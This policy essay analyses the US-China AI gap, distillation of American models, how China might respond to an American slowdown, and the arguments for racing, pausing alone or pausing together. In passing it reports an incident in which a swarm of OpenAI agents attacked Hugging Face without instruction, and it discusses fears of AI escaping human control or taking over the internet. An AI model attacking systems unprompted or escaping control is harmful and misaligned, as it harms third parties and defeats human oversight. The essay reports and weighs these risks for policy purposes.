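Mercado gives the example of a weapons factory. A reconnaissance satellite costing billions of dollars can photograph the roof, while a foreign magazine with a $100 subscription may print pictures of the factory floor. Mercado cited an estimate that open sources received about 1 percent of the intelligence budget and proposed doubling that share. The estimate dates from the 1990s, but open-source work is still cheap enough that cost is a poor reason not to do it.

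Secret sources are not always better than open ones. Analysts often don't know who is behind a secret report. According to Mercado, the CIA described a single source in several ways, which may have made the evidence for Iraqi weapons look stronger than it was. Chinese agents once sold a CIA office embellished articles from provincial newspapers as inside information. But a secret source may provide the only direct evidence about a model that a company keeps to itself.

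Open sources could also become less useful. The Hoover Institution's advisory *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the changes under way in Chinese science. American policy may make the problem worse, because restricting joint research to prevent theft leaves fewer American scientists who know what their Chinese colleagues are doing. The Quincy Institute argues that the United States will see less of new science if China becomes the centre of international collaboration, and recommends protecting the most sensitive technologies while keeping basic research open.

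China can't easily cut off every source of information. Its companies have to release models if they want customers abroad, and large data centres remain visible from above. Analysts can save copies of documents before they disappear, and if a laboratory suddenly stops publishing, that is worth investigating. Still, a centre that relied only on publications would slowly lose track of the most sensitive work.

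A more independent body, like the National Science Foundation, would be freer to tell officials what they did not want to hear, but they might not read its reports. China's analysts have excellent access to the governments they serve but less freedom to contradict them. SCSP, a Washington think tank, proposes dividing the work between a dedicated open-source organisation and a separate National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center that would serve policymakers directly. This would give collectors some distance from policy, but the two organisations might quarrel over the same evidence.

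A sensible compromise would be a small staff that works from open sources, has its own budget and produces a quarterly estimate of the rival's progress. CAISI would supply test results, the intelligence agencies would add what they knew about unreleased models, and American companies would report their own progress in confidence. Hannas warned that token monitoring can be "worse than useless" because officials take it as proof that somebody is watching. The staff would therefore need enough people to update the estimate every quarter, and a named official would have to respond to it.

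Publishing the estimate would let outsiders find mistakes, but it would also reveal to China what the Americans were watching. Keeley (2024) observes that when governments learn how someone is spying on them, they block the source or use it to deceive. Keeley was writing about leaked secrets, but the same could happen to open sources. If analysts announced that they had found a training project through purchasing notices, China might withhold or falsify the next one.

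The government could publish its estimated range for the gap and its confidence in that range, keep the most fragile indicators secret, and let a few independent reviewers see everything. Even the range has some value to China, and a close and hostile follower that learns how small the gap is may cut its safety work to win. Officials might therefore sometimes have good reason to delay publication. They should set the rules for delays in advance, because otherwise they could withhold an estimate simply because it did not support their policy.

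## Predicting how a rival responds to a slowdown

A leader that slows down gives its rivals less to learn from. Rivals that depend on its models and methods may slow down too, but the others will keep advancing at their old speed and close the gap. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the important gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down.

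Drafting means any way a follower gains speed from the leader's work. ChinaTalk borrows the word from cycling, where it means riding in another rider's slipstream. Companies in the same country can also draft behind each other, but most of the published evidence is about China and the United States.

### What distillation is worth

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the channel with the best evidence. American companies increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. They now use more than half their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the finished model's answers gets part of the benefit without paying for the failed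 attempts.

Toner told the Senate that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. That month the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

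China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs also dispute that distillation explains their progress. But Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distill models, including without the owner's permission. When ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned distilling other companies' models in July 2026, he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His admission is good evidence that distillation helps, though it also gave him an excuse for weaker models.

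The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a follower's gain depends on how much compute it has for training, and not on the number of messages alone. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that distillation can replace several times as much training compute on a science test and far more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that the saving for broad ability is several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy.

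The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has used such evidence to estimate how many months distillation takes off the American lead. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used experiments such as those with DeepSeek's R1 to estimate that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation.

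IFP's figures fit a rule in which each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times is two doublings, or 6.5 months. By the same rule, a compute ratio of ten to one, which Epoch AI uses for its typical "compute-poor" lab, implies a lead of only 10.8 months. If the actual lag is 6.5 months, that leaves just 4.3 months to attribute to distillation. At seven to one, which is closer to the ratio between the two countries' totals, it leaves only 2.6. The estimate of distillation's effect therefore depends heavily on whose chips IFP counted. IFP also campaigns for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so a high estimate supports the policies it favors.

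Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He calculates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve the later stages of training, but he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He doesn't think distillation is crucial, because large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much. Lambert was writing about the 16 million exchanges known in February. The later figures weaken his argument about volume but not the one about reinforcement learning.

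The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models trail American ones by a steady interval because each American release starts a new cycle of copying. But a steady ratio between American and Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag, and Epoch AI tentatively prefers that explanation.

### What else a follower gains

Followers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although little about it was public. Followers benefit partly from knowing that something can be done. But they still have to train a new model, which may take another three months. Leaders also copy followers.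 Chan describes methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot developed to process long texts with less compute, and any American lab can read about them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods help followers much more than leaders.

A follower can save compute by adopting efficiency gains the leader has already proven and skipping the experiments that failed. The saving could be large, since labs spend most of their compute on experiments. But the saving is clearly only partial, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

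ChinaTalk reports that leading labs pay a premium for the newest training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that sellers often offer the same environments more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months this saves a lab that is behind.

There is no such estimate for theft either, and an average would be misleading because years might pass without a serious theft, and then a single stolen model could close the whole gap. A leader's best models can still be stolen after it slows down.

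Access to the leader's chips is different because it doesn't shrink when the leader slows down. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If Washington limited how much compute American labs could use, more chips might even become available to Chinese customers, unless export and rental rules prevented it.

### The ChinaTalk estimate

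In December 2026 ChinaTalk used this evidence to predict what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought, and the AI Futures Project had already described how the United States might pace its AI development. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had combined their work with the estimates of distillation to ask how China would respond. This matters for plans such as the AI Futures Project's "Domestic-first Plan A", which tilmanr and Schaeffer recommend if no deal with China is possible. Under that plan, American companies would agree on a pace among themselves while China stayed free to continue.

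ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It starts with the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023, then adds the time China saves by following, or "drafting". For that it uses IFP's figure of 6.5 months, but guesses that the true figure is a little higher because distillation is only one way of following.

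The total agrees with the 13 months IFP expected from compute alone, but the two figures aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its main input from the same IFP estimate. ChinaTalk also thinks the American lead is really about two months longer, because American companies hold back their best models before release. The headline figures seem to leave this out. Including it would put China about nine months behind now and 15 or 16 without drafting.

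These numbers measure how far behind China is, but they are weak evidence of how fast it is advancing. If China couldn't draw on American advances, it might be 13 or 14 months behind and still advance as fast as the United States, as long as its compute kept growing at the same rate.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

One of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers restricts what American labs can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. A lab that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its progress.

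By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, halving American compute would eventually cut a lead of 6.5 months to 3.25. Cutting compute to a quarter would eventually remove the lead if China kept the full benefit of drafting, but China probably wouldn't, because it would have less to learn from the Americans as it caught up. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore plausible for moderate limits and doubtful for severe ones. It is also less certain for limits on automated research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI was speeding up research only slightly, but expected the effect to grow within a few years. A lab that gave up a large speed-up while its rival kept it could lose ground quickly.

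The other kind of slowdown lets labs keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

Suppose an American company holds each model for two months, and a Chinese company matches it six months after release and publishes at once. The American company is really eight months ahead. Now suppose it holds its models for six months longer:

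- If the Chinese company depends entirely on released models, it still needs six months after each release, so the real lead grows to 14 months.
- If it doesn't depend on them at all, the real lead stays at eight months, and both companies release equally good models in the same month.

The real outcome is probably between the two cases. Even in the first case the lead can't grow forever, because by ChinaTalk's figures Chinese developers working alone would be only about 13 to 16 months behind. The result also assumes that nobody steals or leaks the models while the labs hold them. Longer holds don't slow development, so they don't reduce the danger from systems that the labs use internally.

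### How far a slower rival stretches a lead

If a rival doesn't change its speed, a leader that slows down can gain at most the length of its lead as extra time for safety work. It can gain more if the rival also slows down. If the lead is L months and the rival, after slowing, keeps a fraction k of its speed advantage over the slowed leader, the leader gains L/k months.

For example, if a leader that is six months ahead stops completely and the rival continues at its old speed, k is 1 and the lead lasts six months. If the rival slows to half its old speed, k is 0.5 and the lead lasts 12 months.

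The formula also works for a partial slowdown. Suppose the leader drops to half speed. A rival at its old speed would close the gap by half a month every month, but with k at 0.5 it closes the gap by only a quarter of a month. The lead lasts 24 months, in which the leader makes 12 months of progress, so the leader has again gained 12 months of extra time.

| Share of the rival's speed advantage that survives (k) | Time gained with a 4-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With an 8-month lead |
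|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 4 months | 5.3 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

This arithmetic is illustrative, and nobody has measured k. A value above 1 means the rival speeds up in response. L should be the time the follower, at its old speed, would need to reach the leader's present level. Published lags are usually backward-looking, and scaling01 warns that the forward-looking figure is more uncertain because it is a forecast.

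ChinaTalk's estimate gives a rough idea of how low k could be. China is now 6.5 months behind the United States with drafting, and would be about 13.5 months behind working alone. If the United States stopped completely, drafting ended that day, and China's own research continued at its old pace, China would need about 13.5 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. In that case, k would be 6.5 divided by 13.5, or about 0.48.

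But the models that American companies have already released would stay available during a halt. Chinese labs could keep learning from them and might catch up in as little as 6.5 months, which would make k equal to 1. To pull ahead, they would then need their own research. On ChinaTalk's figures, they might not do so until the thirteenth or fourteenth month, or sooner if a copied model gave their researchers a head start. A leader that only wants to avoid being overtaken may therefore have much more time than one that wants to stay clearly in front.

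### Why China might keep its speed

Chinese labs may be able to make progress on their own once they are close to the frontier. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that there is "real innovation going on" in Chinese models. A model trained on another model's outputs can also surpass it. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

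An American slowdown might also push Chinese companies to stop imitating. Zhang told his staff that distillation would let ByteDance close the gap but rarely overtake, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave a similar warning about imitation in 2024, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. With fewer new American models to copy, other companies would have more reason to follow ByteDance.

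But Chinese labs would still have to make their discoveries with far fewer chips. Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed the Transformer design behind today's language models, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. AI Under Heaven adds that Chinese innovations mostly help to build products that imitate American ones. China is likely to keep advancing after an American slowdown, but for some time it probably couldn't replace everything it gains from following American labs.

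China would depend less on foreign chips if its own were better. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That share could rise just because fewer foreign chips get in, so it doesn't show that China will have more compute. CXMT, the Chinese company developing fast memory for AI chips, is making a type that South Korean companies were already shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates Huawei's flagship chip slightly below Nvidia's H20 for training. Huawei is catching up in the links between chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the capacity of its links at less than half that of Nvidia's.

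Slow progress in chips can still matter if a slowdown lasts years. Suppose the leader stops with a six-month lead, and k is 0.25 for a year, then returns to 1 when new chips arrive. The rival takes 12 months to close the first half of the gap and only three to close the rest. A leader that had based its plans on the rival's pace in the first year would have little time to react.

Beijing could also respond by spending more. There is little direct evidence that it would, but Chinese officials and commentators distrust the American debate. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026), the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua says that American companies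 "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A government that believes this has no reason to slow down. But money can't quickly buy China the advanced chips and memory it lacks, so extra funding would probably speed up its AI development only gradually.

China may slow down for reasons of its own. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Beijing may face a similar decision when a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed Washington. ChinaTalk's set of scenarios, also titled *China's Mythos Moment*, treats it as plausible that Beijing would allow a normal release, restrict the model to trusted organisations, or keep it secret. Secrecy would mislead the United States most, because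 China could seem to have slowed down when it had only stopped releasing its best models.

Researchers might leave American labs if limits on compute made their work less interesting, but they wouldn't necessarily go to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. An investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that a shortage of chips could also drive Chinese engineers abroad.

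Customers could move more easily. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose revenue, though it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so taking even 5 percent of the American companies' revenue would increase their own by half. But serving the new customers would take chips away from training.

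### What tighter access did in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs strengthened their defences against distillation. These measures are a partial test of how much Chinese progress depends on American help.

IFP estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled ones another fifth. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, losing all the rented chips would add about 1.3 months to China's lag, and losing both would add about 2.8. ChinaTalk's earlier count put the rented share at over a third, in which case the rental rules alone would add about two months. These are the effects of perfect enforcement, but middlemen may still be able to rent capacity for Chinese clients in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to a consultant quoted by Hindustan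 Times.

The rules seem to have had an effect. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Tom's Hardware cites reports of spare data-centre capacity in Asia, which suggests that Chinese customers lost access. Earlier enforcement had also reduced trade along one route. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere.

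American labs also report success against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are judging their own work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

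Cutting the data a rival can obtain from a model by 90 to 99 percent might still leave enough to be useful. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Such a cut would have left MiniMax with 1 to 10 billion tokens, though matching a newer model probably takes more than matching R1 did.

The labs also can't control some sources of data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can buy records of other people's conversations with American models. When a model writes software, its code and most of its actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, so rivals can train on both and check the code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, this kind of programming is where China has benefited most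 from following the United States and has come closest to catching up.

The models released so far can't show how much these changes have slowed China. A lag can't grow by more than a month each month, even if the follower stops completely. Anthropic described its stronger defences in October and the rental rules followed in mid-November, so by early December they could have added only a month or two to China's lag. That is too little to detect when estimates of the gap differ by four months. Many of the models released that autumn were also trained at least partly before the changes.

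Other things changed at the same time. The wider gap on Artificial Analysis' index in November came after new American releases and a change in the tests. Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have big stocks of Nvidia chips, which would delay the effect on them, while start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have smaller reserves. Tencent's warning may also have been partly an excuse for disappointing models. A single release can also change how large the gap appears. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria recalls that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead in the months before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared.

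American companies also kept releasing better models throughout the autumn, so nobody has yet seen how China would react to a real slowdown. The effect of lost access should be easier to measure in 2027 if evaluators run the new Chinese models on the same private tests as the old ones. ByteDance would be a useful comparison because it gave up distillation before the defences improved. If IFP's estimate is right and the defences hold, companies that relied on distillation should fall several months further behind the frontier, while ByteDance should lose much less ground.

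## Choosing between racing, slowing alone and slowing together

People who agree on the size of the American lead can still disagree about how to use it. Some want to keep every month of it. Some would give up part of it to do more safety work, and some would slow down only if rivals did too. Others think a rival's pace shouldn't decide the matter at all.

Suppose the US government estimates that the country is eight months ahead of China, but the real lead may be only three. Suppose also that safety researchers need American developers to stop improving their models for six months, and that China will keep its present speed unless it agrees to stop too.

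### Keeping every month of the lead

David Sacks' claim that "every month counts" summarizes the racing position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that Trump is right.

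The case for racing is strongest if a small lead can turn into a lasting one. AI models already do part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If models came to do nearly all of it, the first country to reach that point might quickly extend its lead, and a country that had delayed by a month beforehand could end up much more than a month behind. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they describe the fear that a far more capable AI might make an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts.

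In the example, a racer doesn't stop, because stopping for six months would leave the United States two months ahead at best and three months behind at worst, and a racer finds neither acceptable. Taken literally, "every month counts" means racing whatever the lead is, so a racer has little use for a better estimate of it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't bring military dominance, since manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This is the hardest question for advocates of racing, because they value each month so highly on the assumption that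 AI will become that powerful, which would also make unfinished safety work very dangerous.

American policy hasn't consistently followed the racing argument either. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government isn't fully committed to a race. China was short of these chips, and officials who believed that every month counted would be unlikely to approve their sale.

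Racing could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, because the other side might see attacking as its last chance to avoid permanent inferiority.

### Spending part of the lead on safety

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for using the lead as a safety margin. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely and build a healthy lead so that it would have "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead" when AI began to improve itself rapidly. In his view, Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

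Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would neither attack first nor reject the terms. They add that sole control of superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Their most practical objection is that officials might not use the lead to proceed cautiously. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be safe.

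More recent versions of the argument call for slowing down sooner. ChinaTalk expects moderate limits on American companies to leave them ahead, and concludes that the United States could regulate them without first reaching agreement with China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than the usual figures suggest, especially if it is judged by whether China could go on to push the frontier much further itself.

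Anthropic has tried slowing alone on a small scale. It delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's security and its alignment, which means how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

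Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much these measures would delay dangerous systems. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the median delays are:

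| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait has these effects only if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimates are also very uncertain.

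In Lifland's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. But if the figure is roughly right, the delay can't reduce Anthropic's lead in capability by much, and "very substantial" is an exaggeration. The delay may still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a model, since a single theft could reduce that lead by far more than six weeks.

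In Gan's model of competing AI companies, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. The industry therefore gets only part of the safety benefit that a rule for every company would bring.

In the example, a government that treats its lead as a safety margin can do the work in two stages. It stops for three months, which is safe at either estimate, and keeps measuring China's progress. If the lead was eight months, the United States is now five months ahead and can stop for another three. If the lead was three months, the two countries are now level, and the government must choose between leaving the work half done and falling behind. It could avoid that choice if China also slowed to half speed, because the three-month lead would then last six months.

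The best objection is that this margin is much too small. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helped with safety research. If the work took three years, an eight-month lead would cover less than a quarter of it.

### Slowing together while others check

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP. In the text reprinted by Clark, the signatories warn that automated AI research could advance beyond human control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

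According to Fortune (2026), the signatories want Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a slowdown. They don't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to don't want a pause. Some employees go further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

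In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would rather slow down together. Fast monitoring can change this if the danger is high enough, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each side is then better off slowing down if it believes the other will too.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

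Amodei said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that now worry him, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra "year or two" studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
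2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman and Musk backed the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists on the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on its access to chips and to American models.

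Amodei's extra year or two is hard to reconcile with this condition unless China also slows down. At its present speed, China would close an eight-month lead before the United States had gained 12 extra months. Gaining 12 would require China to lose a third of its speed advantage over the slowed American companies, and gaining 24 would require it to lose two thirds. The agreement among democracies is therefore probably not enough, although limits on chips and distillation might provide part of the needed slowdown.

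The condition also gives Beijing little reason to join. China would have to slow down, stay behind and accept continued restrictions on chips. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei could answer that China would also be safer, but a government that distrusts his motives would probably want something more concrete in return.

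Lifland, by contrast, complains that Amodei asks for too little. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again rejects a pause. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

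In the example, the size of the American lead hardly matters if both countries really stop for six months, because the United States ends as far ahead as it began, by either eight or three months. But if China secretly keeps going, the lead shrinks by a month every month. The United States could miss the cheating for all six months and still be two months ahead if it started with an eight-month lead. With a three-month lead, it would have to discover the cheating and restart within three months to stay ahead. Officials who aren't sure of their lead therefore need faster monitoring.

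### Setting the pace by the danger alone

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three risks. A rival could overtake the United States, the competition could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. Losing control differs from the usual dangers of an arms race because it harms the winner too, so it hardly matters who builds the first superintelligent system if that system escapes control. Katja Grace made a similar argument in her 2023 *Time* article "AI Is Not an Arms Race".

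The strength of this argument depends on how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. That shows serious concern among experts, but a system that seeks power won't necessarily get it, so the figure isn't an estimate of catastrophe.

Some politicians would set a fixed limit that doesn't depend on China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

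Others doubt that there is much of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues point out that the two countries don't guard AI as they guarded nuclear weapons research, and that China doesn't publicly act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the story. They worry that China may start racing if it hears often enough that it is in a race.

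The prize for winning may also be smaller than racers assume. Rendall and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, among others, for the idea that AI could make countries so rich that scarcity would largely stop causing conflict. If both countries expected that, winning would matter less, and in the formal models a smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

The evidence that Beijing isn't racing is fairly good, since it turned down chips it could have used. But Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier. A company that follows American models only to win customers could still reach the same dangerous capabilities.

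A rival's pace still matters when the danger is shared. If China were going to build the same uncontrollable system three months later, an American halt would save nobody unless those three months made the system safer or changed China's plans. Some people therefore treat the danger as a reason to build the system first and more carefully. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the two countries work together on safety research, which would help whichever built it first. They acknowledge that other developers could eventually build such systems on ordinary hardware. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

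In the example, people who hold this position would do the six months of work whichever estimate of the lead they used. They would also share the results with China, so that being overtaken would do less harm. Sharing makes sense for methods of controlling AI, but less sense for research that would also make models more capable.

| Position | If the lead is 8 months | If the lead is 3 months | What matters most to know |
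|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every month | Don't stop, and stay 8 months ahead | Don't stop, and stay 3 months ahead | Whether AI can be controlled without the extra work |
| Spend part of the lead | Stop for 6 months and end 2 months ahead | Stop for 3 months and end level, with half the work done | How large the lead is |
| Slow together | Both stop, and the lead stays at 8 months | Both stop, and the lead stays at 3 months | Whether China has stopped |
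| Set the pace by the danger | Stop for 6 months and end 2 months ahead | Stop for 6 months and end 3 months behind | How much the work reduces the danger |

### Which disagreements are about facts

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years. Bauschard disagrees with those who favor racing about whether a small lead in AI brings lasting power. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, though perhaps not before governments have to decide.

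People also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Delay also has downsides. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure many other diseases.

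A rough calculation separates the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the American lead is only three months, in which case stopping for six months lets China overtake. Suppose also that the safety work lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. Stopping is then worth it only if being overtaken is less than a tenth as bad as a disaster, because 5 is a tenth of 50. The harm of being overtaken has to include any disaster that a careless China might cause.

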